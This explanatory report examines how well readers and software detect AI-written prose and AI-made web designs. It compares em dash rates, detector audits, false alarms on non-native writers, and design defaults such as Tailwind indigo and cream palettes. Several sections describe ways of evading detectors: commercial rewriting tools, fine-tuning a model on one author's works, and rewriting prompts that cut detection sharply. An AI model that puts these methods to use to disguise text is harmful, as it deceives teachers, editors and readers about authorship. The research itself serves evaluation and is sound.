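Telling the models to write plain paragraphs removed nearly all the headings, lists and bold type from every model's essays, but its effect on dashes ranged from almost none to complete removal. The eight published human essays Freeburg used for comparison averaged 3.2 dashes per 1,000 words and ranged from 0.3 to 17.1. Eight of the twelve models exceeded that average without the instruction, but only three did with it. Even GPT-4.1 used fewer dashes than the human essay with the most.

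These rates make the em dash a sign of some models but not others. If dashes fell at random and people used them at the average rate in those eight essays, about 62% of 300-word human texts would contain at least one, compared with 96% of GPT-4.1's and 35% of GPT-5.4's. Finding a dash would then slightly favour AI authorship if the suspected model were GPT-4.1 (a likelihood ratio of about 1.5) and human authorship if it were GPT-5.4 (about 0.6). For Claude Opus 4.6, the request for plain paragraphs would lower the ratio from 1.5 to about 0.1. These ratios are rough, because real dashes cluster and eight published essays are a poor guide to how most people write. But a reader who doesn't know which model a writer might have used, or with what instructions, can't tell which ratio applies.

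Freeburg also explicitly told four of the models not to use em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 complied fully, but GPT-4.1 still used 3.9 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.6. In longer essays of about 5,000 words, GPT-4.1 used 7.0 per 1,000 words with the same instruction.

The individual figures are imprecise because most come from ten essays, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's come from three. When Freeburg repeated the plain-paragraph test with GPT-4.1, the instruction cut its dashes by 29%, compared with 14% the first time. Such variation is much too small to explain the gap between GPT-4.1 and Llama.

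### OpenAI's change to ChatGPT

These tests sent requests directly to the models. Most people use an app instead, and ChatGPT's app lets them save custom instructions, which apply to all their conversations. On 14 November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would now follow a custom instruction to avoid em dashes. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* reported that the chatbot previously did not follow such instructions. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence* reported that OpenAI confirmed the change in a post on Threads.

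The change applied to people who asked for it. Digital Trends warned that a request typed into an ordinary prompt might still fail. TechRadar's AI editor wrote in *The days of the em dash being a ChatGPT giveaway are over* that ChatGPT sometimes went back to using dashes despite the request. Even so, the editor no longer assumed that a dash meant ChatGPT was involved.

People who want to hide their use of AI have a reason to choose a setting that turns off dashes, while people who don't care may never open the settings. Dashes therefore become least useful for detecting those who are hiding their AI use, the group a suspicious reader most wants to identify.

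OpenAI can also change how ChatGPT writes by default for everyone. Freeburg cites an earlier post in which Altman acknowledged that the company had adjusted ChatGPT's em dash use in response to users' preferences. The drop from 10.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in GPT-4.1 to 1.4 in GPT-5.4 may be another deliberate adjustment, although the experiment cannot show why it happened.

### Describing the differences to the model

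Wang and colleagues, whose readers judged texts in nine languages, tried to reduce differences that are harder to name in an instruction than punctuation. In their prompts, they explained to the models how human and AI writing differed in concreteness, cultural nuance and variety. This partly closed the gaps in more than half the cases. Readers became less accurate but still did much better than chance, so the prompts had not removed everything readers could notice.

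One reason may be that a model cannot supply everything a user asks for. It can leave out bullet points on request, but asking it for local detail helps only if it has information about the place.

### Training a model on one author

A user can go beyond prompting and fine-tune a model, which means training it on additional examples. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared the two methods. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The researchers gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same task, with instructions and sample passages. For each of 30 of the authors, they also fine-tuned a version of ChatGPT on that author's complete works.

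Pangram missed almost all the fine-tuned excerpts. GPTZero caught 91% of the prompted excerpts but none of the fine-tuned ones. Readers with creative writing training strongly preferred the human excerpts to the prompted ones. After fine-tuning, the researchers estimated from a statistical model that these readers had a 58% chance of choosing the AI excerpt for writing quality, and that other college-educated readers had a 70% chance.

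The fine-tuned models were not noticeably better at imitating authors with more text to train on, so fine-tuning did not depend on an unusually large body of work. The detectors dated from 2025 and had probably been trained on little text of this kind, so the excerpts may still have contained traces of AI that the detectors missed.

### The Chicago audit of detectors

The fine-tuning result is one extreme. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an open-source detector trained on GPT-2 output, on more ordinary text. They collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: news, blogs, product reviews, restaurant reviews, novels and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage.

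The table shows the results with each detector's threshold set at the midpoint of its scoring scale. The range in the last column covers the four models.

| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% |
| RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% |

RoBERTa missed few AI passages only because it labeled almost every passage as AI. Someone who tried this free tool and someone who tried Pangram would reach opposite conclusions about whether detection works.

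Very short passages were harder to classify. Among passages under 50 words, Pangram wrongly flagged as AI 1.9% of human-written product reviews and 2.5% of human-written restaurant reviews. It still caught most of the AI passages, though it missed 22% of Claude Opus 4's news snippets, apparently two out of nine. Originality.ai did not score some of these passages because they were too short.

Jabarian and Imas also ran the AI passages through a commercial tool that rewrites text to evade detectors. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer rewritten passages, much as the best experienced readers had caught paraphrased articles. GPTZero missed around half or more in most categories.

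Jabarian and Imas recommend that potential users of a detector first choose the highest false alarm rate they can accept. Users can then set each detector's threshold to stay under that cap and compare how much AI text each one still catches. With a cap of 0.5%, or one wrong accusation per 200 human texts, only Pangram kept its ability to detect AI text.

A detector that caught 99% of AI text at that cap would have a likelihood ratio of 198. If AI wrote 20% of the essays a teacher received, a flagged essay would have a 98% chance of being AI-written. If AI wrote 1% of them, the chance would be 67%, so one in three flagged students would be innocent. No visible sign discussed so far both appears in most AI text and comes close to that ratio.

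The audit gave the detectors some advantages. The researchers chose thresholds using the same passages they used to measure performance, and their AI text came from a single kind of prompt. Pangram raised no false alarms in 1,992 passages, but its actual false-alarm rate on similar text could plausibly be as high as 0.15%.

GPTZero objected that the researchers had read the wrong field in its software's output. In the company's own rerun for 2026, its detector caught 99.3% of the AI text with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, and was more accurate than Pangram. GPTZero has a commercial interest in that result, but the Chicago data give its objection some support. In those data, GPTZero's false alarm rate was exactly the same at all five thresholds tested, which would be odd for a graded probability but normal for a nearly yes-or-no answer.

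### Audits with models from 2026

The best detectors can still identify ordinary text from newer AI models. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) reports a small test in which Pangram and GPTZero both correctly classified all 200 human texts and all 200 texts from recent models.

Epoch AI, a research group, ran a tougher test of three commercial detectors, using versions available in June 2026. The test included pre-ChatGPT writing by 99 authors and text from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to The Decoder, none of the detectors missed more than 0.7% of the plain AI text. Pangram and GPTZero wrongly flagged none of the 495 human passages, while Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%.

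The models then received five passages by an author and imitated the style. Pangram missed 10.1% of the imitations and GPTZero 10.8%. Counting the label "mixed" as a detection lowered these figures to 6.1% and 8.8%. Imitation from a few samples made errors much more common, but the detectors still caught about nine in ten imitations. In the earlier study, nearly all the text from models fine-tuned on an author's complete works went undetected, though that study used different models and detector versions.

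Desai and colleagues ran the largest of these tests, using 36,427 documents from 24 public collections. Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, a general-purpose model that received only a prompt, each detected 97% of the fully AI-generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but Gemini's similar performance suggests that this connection does not explain the result.

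Chatbots have become much better at telling whether AI wrote a text. On a sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, from 2024, correctly identified who wrote the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are averages over four combinations of human and AI ideas and prose, including human drafts that AI had edited.

Results on public collections might overstate this ability, since the models could have seen the documents in training. But on 200 newer stories, accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. More recent news articles are harder to assess because nobody can be sure that people wrote them. The models called between 0.5% and 5% of the articles AI when Pangram called them human, but the models may have been right about some of them.

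### Text that people and AI wrote together

Most of these audits compare purely human text with purely AI text. Editing blurs that distinction and makes detector results easy to misread. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had Gemini 3 Flash either polish 642 published abstracts or write new ones from the articles. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the untouched abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Pangram caught about 97% of the newly written abstracts, and GPTZero caught about 85%.

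Pangram also flagged 64% of the polished abstracts from the earlier period and 80% of those from 2023 to 2025. GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%, respectively. Karr and colleagues treat these flags as a risk to honest writers, since some institutions allow AI to improve wording. But the model was prompted to rewrite the prose, so the flags were not errors. A teacher cannot tell from a flag whether a student broke a rule, because the rule may concern who did the thinking.

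After a commercial rewriting tool altered the AI text, neither detector flagged more than 4% of it. In the Chicago audit, Pangram had still detected text altered by a different tool, so a detector's success against one tool is weak evidence that it will succeed against another. Karr and colleagues did not check whether the altered abstracts kept their scientific meaning, and some might have been useless to a real author.

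Light AI edits are harder to detect than heavy ones. In tests reported in *SnapJudge* (2026), a paper on detecting AI in scientific text, the most sensitive of six detectors caught 65% of passages that AI had polished heavily but only 8% of those with extremely minor changes. *SnapJudge* also found that Pangram 4's success depended strongly on passage length.

The rate of false alarms also depends on how a user counts uncertain labels. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, and both rarely labeled them "AI". For GPTZero, counting "mixed" labels as AI and accepting less confident verdicts made false alarms about ten times as common.

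### Writers working in a second language

The most famous evidence against AI detectors is from 2023, when Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on TOEFL English test essays by non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated. They were almost always right about essays by American eighth-graders.

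The likely cause is that many early detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI writing, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT replace words in the TOEFL essays with more native-sounding ones. False alarms fell, even though AI had edited the text. Simplifying the vocabulary of the American essays made false alarms more common.

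That study covers older detectors, which the best current ones have surpassed. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) notes that Turnitin, a company that sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, later reported its own finding of a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Some people suspect that detectors also misjudge autistic writers' work, but the paper cites only anecdotes as evidence.

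A much larger test shows that the false alarm rate depends on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) used 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English writers, each paired with a professionally edited version. One of the researchers works for the editing company. They treated the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022 as human-written. On these, the false alarm rates of 13 publicly available detectors ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple test of how predictable each word was.

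Professional editing also changed how often detectors wrongly flagged manuscripts. MAGE wrongly flagged 16.7% of the original manuscripts and 7.6% of the edited ones, while Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The same edits could therefore make an author's manuscript more or less likely to be flagged, depending on which detector a journal used.

These results show that software need not flag large numbers of non-native writers, but they do not show whether commercial detectors flag them more often than native writers. Park and colleagues did not test Pangram, GPTZero or Turnitin, and had no native writers for comparison. They also did not measure how much AI text Binoculars would catch, and a detector that rarely flags anything will raise few false alarms but miss most AI text. A low average false-alarm rate can also hide a high rate for a small group, as Garland's argument about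 students' styles implies.

Detectors can also misjudge text in other languages. In *Unchecked or Falsely Accused* (2026), one public detector flagged 81.4% of human passages in Kazakh as AI-written and generally rated human text as more AI-like than AI text. Detectors set to raise few false alarms missed much of the AI text. Errors in many other languages are hard to measure. Visokay and colleagues found that the available multilingual test collection left out French, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese, and that its AI text came from 2023 models.

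### Traces without familiar signs

GPT-5.4's output shows that a statistical trace can remain when the signs readers look for are gone. In Freeburg's tests, the model used no markdown and fewer em dashes than the average human essay. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) had it rewrite scientific abstracts. When the model came out in March 2026, the detector Pangram recognised only 34% of these as wholly or partly AI. Pangram's detection improved significantly with an update in May, so the trace was already there in March, but the detector had not been trained to recognise it.

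In Pangram's own test in March, its detector had caught 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text. Ren and colleagues suggest that differences in length or prompts might explain the disagreement. Either way, a detector that was accurate on last year's models may not be accurate on a new one.

They found the same pattern with detectors they trained to judge single sentences from abstracts. Accuracy was almost always above 89% when the AI sentences came from the model used in training. But a detector trained on Llama 3.3's sentences caught only 55% of those by gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model. Even one sentence evidently contains information about its source, though Ren and colleagues note that people find these texts hard to tell apart by reading them.

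In another experiment, researchers developed rewriting instructions that cut the share of AI abstracts Pangram caught from 96% to 27%. They then tried a method that learns from the texts it has to classify. Given examples known to be human and a large unlabelled batch, it picks out the texts in the batch that differ from the human examples. It caught 93.3% of the rewritten AI text. The method works because texts tend to be similar when one model writes them from one set of instructions. It therefore needs a batch, and a teacher with a single suspicious essay could not use it.

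People's writing also changes. To keep AI text out of their human examples, Ren and colleagues used abstracts written before ChatGPT was released. They trained a detector on human abstracts from 2010 and AI rewrites of them. It correctly recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but only 73.4% from 2020. The problem is worse for developers of current detectors, because recent text known to be written by a person is hard to obtain.

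Some lasting traces are visible once somebody points them out. When Desai and colleagues asked models which company had produced a text and why, the models cited hedged claims and missing serial commas for OpenAI, spaces around dashes for Claude, and stock clichés for Gemini. Such habits can also spread between companies. The three most accurate models attributed at least 89% of texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude. This is consistent with reports that the Chinese developers had trained these models on Claude's output. A reader who learned Claude's habits could therefore recognise a text as AI-written but attribute it to the wrong company.

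Detection must have a limit, since the total-variation bound leaves nothing to detect if AI text and human text follow the same distribution. Text from models fine-tuned on a single author may be closer to that limit than anything else tested here, but nobody seems to have trained a detector on such text to find out. Pangram failed in March and recovered in May, so a text that a detector misses may still contain a detectable trace.

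## Measurements of AI-generated web pages and app screens

People use lists of signs to look for AI in web design, much as they do in prose. For *Scoring Show HN submissions for AI design patterns* (2026), Krebs asked several designers what they considered typical of AI. They named fonts, especially the plain sans-serif Inter on every part of a page, and colours, including gradients and a shade called "VibeCode Purple". Vibe coding means making software or a website by describing it to an AI. They also named layouts, such as rows of identical cards with an icon at the top of each, and cards with a coloured stripe along the top or left edge.

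One designer told Krebs that coloured left borders are almost as reliable a sign of AI design as em dashes are of AI text. That may not make them very reliable, since the em dash points towards AI for some models and towards a human author for others. People also used most of these patterns before AI could build a page, so human-made pages can show them too.

### Krebs's scan of Show HN

Krebs then counted the patterns on pages from Show HN, the part of the forum Hacker News where people present things they have made. Submissions had risen sharply, which Krebs attributes to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A script opened the landing pages of 1,590 recent submissions in a browser and read each page's fonts, colours and structure from its code. The script checked for 16 patterns using fixed rules, without an AI model judging how the page looked.

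The script found four or more patterns on 22% of the pages (347), two or three on 32% (508), and one or none on 46% (735). Krebs did not know who or what had made each page, so these figures don't measure how many pages were AI-generated.

A total of 22% could arise whether the patterns are good evidence of AI or worthless. Suppose AI built half the pages. If 40% of the AI pages and 4% of the human ones had at least four patterns, the total would be 22% and the likelihood ratio would be 10. If 22% of both kinds had that many, the total would be the same, but the ratio would be 1.

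If AI built at least half of the 1,590 scanned pages, at most 44% of the AI-built pages had four or more patterns, even if no human-made page did. In that case, a reader who waited for four patterns before suspecting AI would miss most of the AI-built pages.

Krebs checked some results by hand and put false positives at perhaps 5–10%. A false positive here means that the script detected a pattern that wasn't there, so the figure doesn't measure how often human-made pages are mistaken for AI-generated ones. The effect on the results depends on what the percentage refers to. If 5–10% of the detected patterns were wrong, the totals would change little. But if each of the 16 checks independently had a 5–10% chance of detecting a missing pattern, between 19% and 49% of pages with none of the patterns would still appear to have at least two.

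Scoring pages from before 2022 would give a false alarm rate for AI authorship, as old documents do for text. The rate would be rough because fonts and layouts go in and out of fashion regardless of who builds the pages. Krebs also weighted all 16 patterns equally, although a single component library can supply several of them. One of the patterns is the use of a particular library, shadcn/ui. Krebs calls the pages uninspired but not bad, and compares them with the time when everything looked like Bootstrap, an older library.

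### Fifteen models and the same briefs

Comparing AI designs with human ones requires pages of known origin, so Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models and a group of human designers the same briefs in *Design Creativity Bench*. The researchers all work for Kombai, which makes AI tools for interface design and could benefit from evidence that general-purpose models repeat themselves.

The briefs were for app screens such as dashboards, forms and settings pages, whereas Krebs scanned landing pages. One brief described a mortgage application for a brand called Hearthline and included the borrower's name, address and income, but did not specify the layout, fonts or colours. Each of the 80 tasks had two briefs, with the same goal and kind of page but different products and content. The models each completed all 160 briefs and together produced 2,400 designs.

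To compare two designs, software divided each page into blocks, such as navigation bars, tables and panels, and matched the blocks that looked most alike. Large blocks that were visible without scrolling counted most. The researchers trained the software to ignore changes in wording, icons, spacing and colour, but to detect when parts of a block were removed, reordered or rearranged. A separate comparison of colour schemes made up 10% of the final similarity score. The difference between the designs is 1 minus that score.

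The score matched human judgement fairly well. Three reviewers looked at two pairs of designs at a time and chose the pair whose designs were more alike. In the 80 cases with a clear verdict, the software made the same choice 82.5% of the time. When two reviewers both made a choice, they agreed about 85% of the time.

Rusia and colleagues used the differences to calculate two measures. Originality is the average difference between a model's designs and those that other companies' models made from the same briefs. Creative range is the average difference between one model's designs for the two briefs in a task. A model that used the same layout for a mortgage form and a form for another product would have a low creative range, even if no other model used that layout.

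| Designs compared | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Models from different companies, same brief (originality) | 0.592 |
| A human design and a model's design, same brief | 0.764 |
| One model, the two briefs in a task (creative range) | 0.581 |
| Human designs, the two briefs in a task | 0.902 |
| One model, two unrelated tasks | 0.811 |

The models' designs resembled one another more than they resembled the human designs. Changing the product altered a model's design about as little as switching to another company's model did. The human designs for two related briefs differed more than a model's designs for two unrelated tasks did. The models' creative range varied little by kind of page, from 0.554 for settings pages to 0.590 for pages that list items.

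Human designers achieved this variety while following the briefs. Their designs met 98% of the requirements on average, compared with averages of 93% to 99% for the models. The briefs also left plenty of room for different designs. For example, Rusia and colleagues worked out 51 reasonable structures for a single screen on which a clinic manages its staff's permissions. They estimate that two designers working independently would choose the same structure only about 3% of the time. That estimate is based on a language model's judgement of how conventional each choice was, not on what real designers did.

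The human figure of 0.902 probably overstates how much one designer varies. Several people made the designs by adapting examples from online galleries, and different people may have handled the two briefs in a task. The figure therefore reflects differences between designers and between their starting examples, as well as the change of brief. A single designer who did both briefs might have repeated more. The figure of 0.764 compares human designs only with the models' designs, so it doesn't show how much the human designers differed from one another on the same brief.

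OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest originality of the 15 models, at 0.646, but the lowest creative range, at 0.472. Its designs differed from other models' designs but resembled one another. A reader who knew what AI pages generally look like might recognise one by GPT-6 Astra only after seeing several others by it. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 had the widest creative range, at 0.634, but slightly below-average originality.

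An unusual layout is not good evidence of a human designer either. Rusia and colleagues scored 18 more models on the same scale, and those that met the fewest requirements tended to produce the most unusual designs. Seed 1.6 Flash scored 0.810 for originality, above the 0.764 for human designs, but met only 74% of the requirements.

These results describe the models' default style, because the prompts did not ask for variety. They also measure layout far more than the signs on the designers' list. Colour makes up a tenth of the score, so a model could switch from purple to cream without changing its result by much more than 0.1. The study provides no hit rate or false alarm rate for Inter, purple gradients or card borders. Even strong similarity across thousands of pages would be weak evidence of who made any one of them.

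### Similarity between five design tools

In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) compared tools that ordinary users might choose, mainly to test whether the tools built what their explanations described. They gave 24 tasks to ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt, which produced 120 interfaces. Roughly a quarter of the design choices stated in the explanations did not fully appear in the finished pages.

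The researchers also measured how much the tools' designs differed for the same task. In overall appearance, the least similar pair of tools was only 1.3 times as far apart as the most similar pair. The ratio was 1.2 for layout and 1.9 for colour. Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout, while their colours vary more.

The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. Five tools whose pages all differed greatly from one another, but by similar amounts, would also produce a narrow range. The researchers acknowledge that they had no human designs for comparison, so it is unclear whether people given the same tasks would have differed more, less or about the same. UIClip, the software they used to compare appearance, is also only a rough guide. When Rusia and colleagues tested it on whole pages, it agreed with human reviewers in 74% of cases.

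The tools had to write plain web code without component libraries. This restriction may have made the pages more alike than usual, or it may have made them less alike by excluding ready-made parts that many real projects share.

If the finding about colour holds up, no single palette is a reliable sign of AI in general. Claude and Vercel v0 produced the most similar colours, while Bolt and ChatGPT produced the least similar. A reader who learned one tool's colours could easily miss pages made by another.

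### From purple to cream

Anthropic's advice to developers shows that colours can also change between versions of the same company's model. In a guide published in October 2025, Rajasekaran included one prompt instructing Claude to avoid Inter, Arial and purple gradients on white backgrounds, and another suggesting more distinctive fonts, including Playfair Display and Fraunces for an editorial look.

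By 2026 the default had become the cream and terracotta style of Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, headlines in this style use serif fonts such as Georgia, Fraunces and Playfair, often with a word in italics. Anthropic had earlier suggested two of these fonts as a way to avoid the AI look, but they had become part of a new AI look. The guides don't show that the advice caused the change.

Another font, Space Grotesk, lost its value as an alternative even faster. Rajasekaran recommended it for pages with a programming theme, but warned in a different prompt that Claude already used it too often. Krebs also listed it as an AI pattern.

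The move to cream took less than six months. gu-log's *After Opus 4.7* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's advice published on 16 April, already discusses the instruction "do not use cream". A second summary, jc-aiwiki's *Claude prompting best practices*, lists the cream, serif and terracotta style among the tendencies of Opus 4.7, the version before Opus 4.8.

According to Anthropic, generic instructions, such as to avoid cream or "make it clean and minimal", tend to move Opus 4.8 to another fixed palette. People who give the same instruction may therefore get similar pages. Anthropic recommends either specifying exact colours and fonts or having the model propose four visual directions for the user to choose from. A page made either way may show none of the signs of the default design.

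How strongly a cream page suggests AI authorship depends on the type of site. Anthropic considers the style suitable for editorial, hospitality and portfolio sites but a poor fit for dashboards, finance and healthcare. Human designers probably use cream more often for cafés than for hospital dashboards, so treating cream as a sign of AI should misidentify a larger share of human-made café pages.

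OpenAI has also acknowledged that GPT-5.4 tends to produce generic designs without clear instructions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes a prompting playbook that helps designers get better frontend results*. OpenAI advises developers to decide on colours, typography and layout before the model starts.

### Whether the default has changed again

Anthropic's guides to later models leave this unclear. *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* warns that the model may settle into a consistent visual style, but names no colours or fonts. It also repeats the warning about generic instructions. Developers cannot vary Sonnet 5's designs by changing its temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's choices are.

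Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* and *Prompting Claude Fable 5* have no section on a default look. Both guides concentrate on differences from earlier models, so Anthropic could have left out the cream style because it had disappeared or because it had not changed. Anthropic's general guide covers models up to Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, but it lists design defaults as a topic only for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. Its passage about Opus 4.5 and 4.6 still contains the old advice against Inter and purple gradients.

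More recent evidence comes from a skill, which is a file of instructions that Claude can load for a particular kind of task. Anthropic's skill for web design names five looks that AI-generated design clusters around "right now". The version in Tessl's *Frontend Design*, a page in a public registry of skills, was in use by October 2026. The five looks are:

- a cream background with serif headlines and a terracotta accent
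- a near-black background with a single bright green or red accent
- newspaper-style columns with thin lines and square corners
- identical rounded cards with soft grey shadows and decorative gradients
- small all-caps labels above headings, arrows after link text and similar details that appear whatever the subject

Purple and Inter are not on this list. Anthropic notes that the terracotta is often close to an accent colour it uses for Claude, so it looks out of place on a customer's page. The skill includes no counts and doesn't link the looks to particular models. Still, the list is reasonable evidence that cream pages remained common in autumn 2026, because Anthropic put them first and had little reason to warn against a style that had disappeared.

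Many people build pages with instructions like these already in place. Anthropic's *Frontend Design* lists more than 1.1 million installations of the plugin that contains the skill, and still promotes the plugin as a way to avoid purple gradients. If the instructions work, the default look will have a lower hit rate on those users' pages than in tests with bare prompts.

Some layout and type habits have stayed on the lists while the colours changed. The patterns Krebs collected include purple, a badge above the main headline, all-caps labels and one headline word in italics. In the later skill, Anthropic no longer mentions purple but calls extra labels, all-caps text and a single accented word the most common signs of a generated page. These features may last longer as signs than any palette, but both lists record the impressions of people who work with design. Neither Krebs nor Anthropic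 has published a count of how often the same features appear on pages known to be human-made.

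## How judging an interface differs from judging prose

A visitor can judge a web page the same way as a text, by looking for a tell and estimating how strongly it points to AI. The numbers behind that estimate are likely to differ, because people build web pages from shared parts. Hardly any scientists wrote "delve" before ChatGPT, so treating the word as a sign of AI produced very few false alarms at first. Rounded cards and gradient backgrounds were already common on human-made pages when AI began to produce them, so they produced more false alarms from the start.

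### Shared parts before AI

Designers were asking why all websites looked the same well before AI could build one. Goree, Crandall and colleagues tested that impression in *Investigating the Homogenization of Web Design* (2021). They followed the home pages of 100 large American companies from 2003 to 2019, using copies saved by the Internet Archive. Software divided each page into nested rectangles and calculated how much of one layout would have to change to match another.

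The average difference in layout between two companies' websites fell by 44% from 2010 to 2019, and the average difference in colour fell by 32% from 2008 to 2019. Layouts also became more alike in two other collections, one of popular sites and one of sites nominated for the Webby Awards, but colours did not.

Shared libraries are a likely cause. Companies' choice of libraries became more alike over the period, even though the code they wrote for their own pages became less so. Pairs of sites that both used Bootstrap also tended to have more similar layouts. One experienced designer told Goree and colleagues that many software engineers had moved into web design around 2012 to 2014 and overused the libraries' default settings because they lacked design experience. People now make much the same criticism of vibe coding.

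These measurements show that human-made pages converged, but they don't give a false alarm rate for any particular tell. *We scanned 131 AI-built websites*, a small audit by the website-auditing company SiteBlob, comes closer. It compared sites from five families of AI builders with ten sites whose development was led by people. Features such as gradients, rounded cards and generic opening sections appeared on 50.4% of the AI-built sites and 50.0% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 1.

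That ratio is very uncertain because it is based on only ten human-led sites. Five false alarms in ten sites is compatible with a true false alarm rate of about 19% to 81%, so the ratio could plausibly be between 0.6 and 2.7. Even 2.7 is far below the rough estimate of 40 for "delve" at its peak.

### Tailwind's indigo

The purple associated with AI also began as a human default. Tailwind is a widely used toolkit for styling web pages, and its makers also offered ready-made components called Tailwind UI. West's *Why Every AI-Built Website Looks the Same (Blame Tailwind's Indigo-500)* reports that Tailwind's creator, Adam Wathan, half-seriously apologised in August 2025 for the colour of Tailwind UI's buttons. GradientsHub's *AI Color Trend* quotes his post, in which he blamed that choice for "every AI generated UI on earth also being indigo".

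According to Wathan, Tailwind's documentation and examples used a lot of deep purple in the early 2020s, when AI companies were collecting training data. Designers later moved on, but the models had already learned the older fashion. *7 Tells that a UI is AI-Generated*, from the design school The Fountain Institute, instead attributes AI's use of purple to the purple-to-blue gradients common in technology companies' marketing. Neither account has experimental support, but both imply that many people used purple before AI did.

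*Generative AI*, a chapter of HTTP Archive's 2025 report on the state of the web, provides the largest count of these colours. HTTP Archive regularly collects the code of millions of websites, and its researchers searched the style code for the exact indigo of Tailwind's buttons and two other shades associated with AI. Among sites that used Tailwind, the share with these colours had not noticeably surged since ChatGPT's release. The colours became much more common across the whole web because many more sites were using Tailwind. The researchers found no significant increase in gradients, shadows or particular fonts.

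The researchers conclude that the spread of purple may reflect Tailwind's popularity more than AI models' tendency to choose the color. But they also describe Tailwind as the toolkit the main AI models prefer, so some of its growth may come from AI-built pages, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

The share of Tailwind sites that use indigo has stayed flat, but this could happen even if AI uses the color more often than people do. Suppose that 10% of human-made Tailwind sites and 40% of AI-made ones use it. If AI had made 5% of all Tailwind sites, the overall share would be 11.5%, and the rise from 10% would be easy to miss. Many AI-built pages are also evidently missing from the data. In October 2025, the collection contained only 315 addresses hosted by Lovable, a vibe coding tool, although the company says people start 100,000 projects on it every day.

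The search also missed any colour that differed from the three shades by even 1% in lightness. A person looking at the page would not notice such a difference and would still recognise the colour as purple.

Some of the web's best-known human-run sites use Tailwind. In *Tailwind Labs is joining Shopify*, Wathan lists Reddit, X and Shopify among the products it styles, and reports more than 110 million installations a week. That isn't a count of websites, and a site can use Tailwind without looking like its examples. Still, finding Tailwind in a page's code is very weak evidence of whether AI wrote it.

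### One choice can colour a whole page

The purple buttons, links, icons and headings on a page may all come from one decision, because a designer or a model usually picks a main colour and applies it throughout. A reader can mistake them for several separate signs of AI authorship.

Suppose AI makes 20% of pages, and each of five purple elements is twice as common on AI-made pages as on human-made ones. If the elements were independent, finding all five would multiply the odds that AI made the page by 32, raising the probability from 20% to 89%. If one palette determines all five, finding them only doubles the odds, and the probability rises to 33%.

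A single style choice can affect many parts of an interface. In *Generative UI*, Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues at Google (2026) describe a system that answers a user's question by building a web page. They replaced the short passage about style in the model's instructions with a more detailed one that specified colours, fonts and other features. The pages followed the new style, and the model adapted the icons and generated images to match without a separate request. The researchers show this with screenshots but did not measure how completely the old look disappeared.

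A long text usually offers more separate clues than an interface does. The freelancers who accurately detected AI articles relied on many kinds of clue. A writer makes hundreds of small choices in an article, although these, like the choices in an interface, aren't fully independent. Nobody seems to have counted the independent clues in a typical interface, so the claim that interfaces offer fewer is an inference from how people and models build them.

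Looking at more pages of the same site may not help much in judging whether AI designed it. The pages normally share one set of style rules, so 20 purple pages can result from a single choice, unlike independent posts from a bot account. Several unrelated sites by the same maker would be more informative, because the maker could have chosen a new look for each.

The same dependence makes a page's appearance easy to change. Someone can give the model a brand's colours and fonts in a few lines, or change the main colour by hand afterwards. Habits of prose are harder to remove all at once, as Wang and colleagues found when they described the differences to the models. No comparable experiment has tested whether people can recognise AI-made pages after a change of style. People might still recognise some of them by their layout, since a new palette and font can leave the order of the sections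 unchanged.

### When sameness is good design

A dull, predictable essay disappoints most readers, but a predictable payment form is easier to use. Goree and colleagues point out that familiar patterns may have been thoroughly tested and that new visitors may already know how they work. A careful human designer therefore has good reason to put the menu where other sites put it.

In *Usable but Conventional* (2026), Romero, Wiese and colleagues compared how conventional human and AI designs seemed to people. They asked 92 students, nearly all in computer science, to rate ten screen designs for software that plans activities for autistic pupils. Five AI tools had each made one design, and a researcher with experience in the field had made the other five. Without knowing this, the students rated each design on eight scales from −3 to 3, including one from conventional to inventive and another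 from usual to leading edge.

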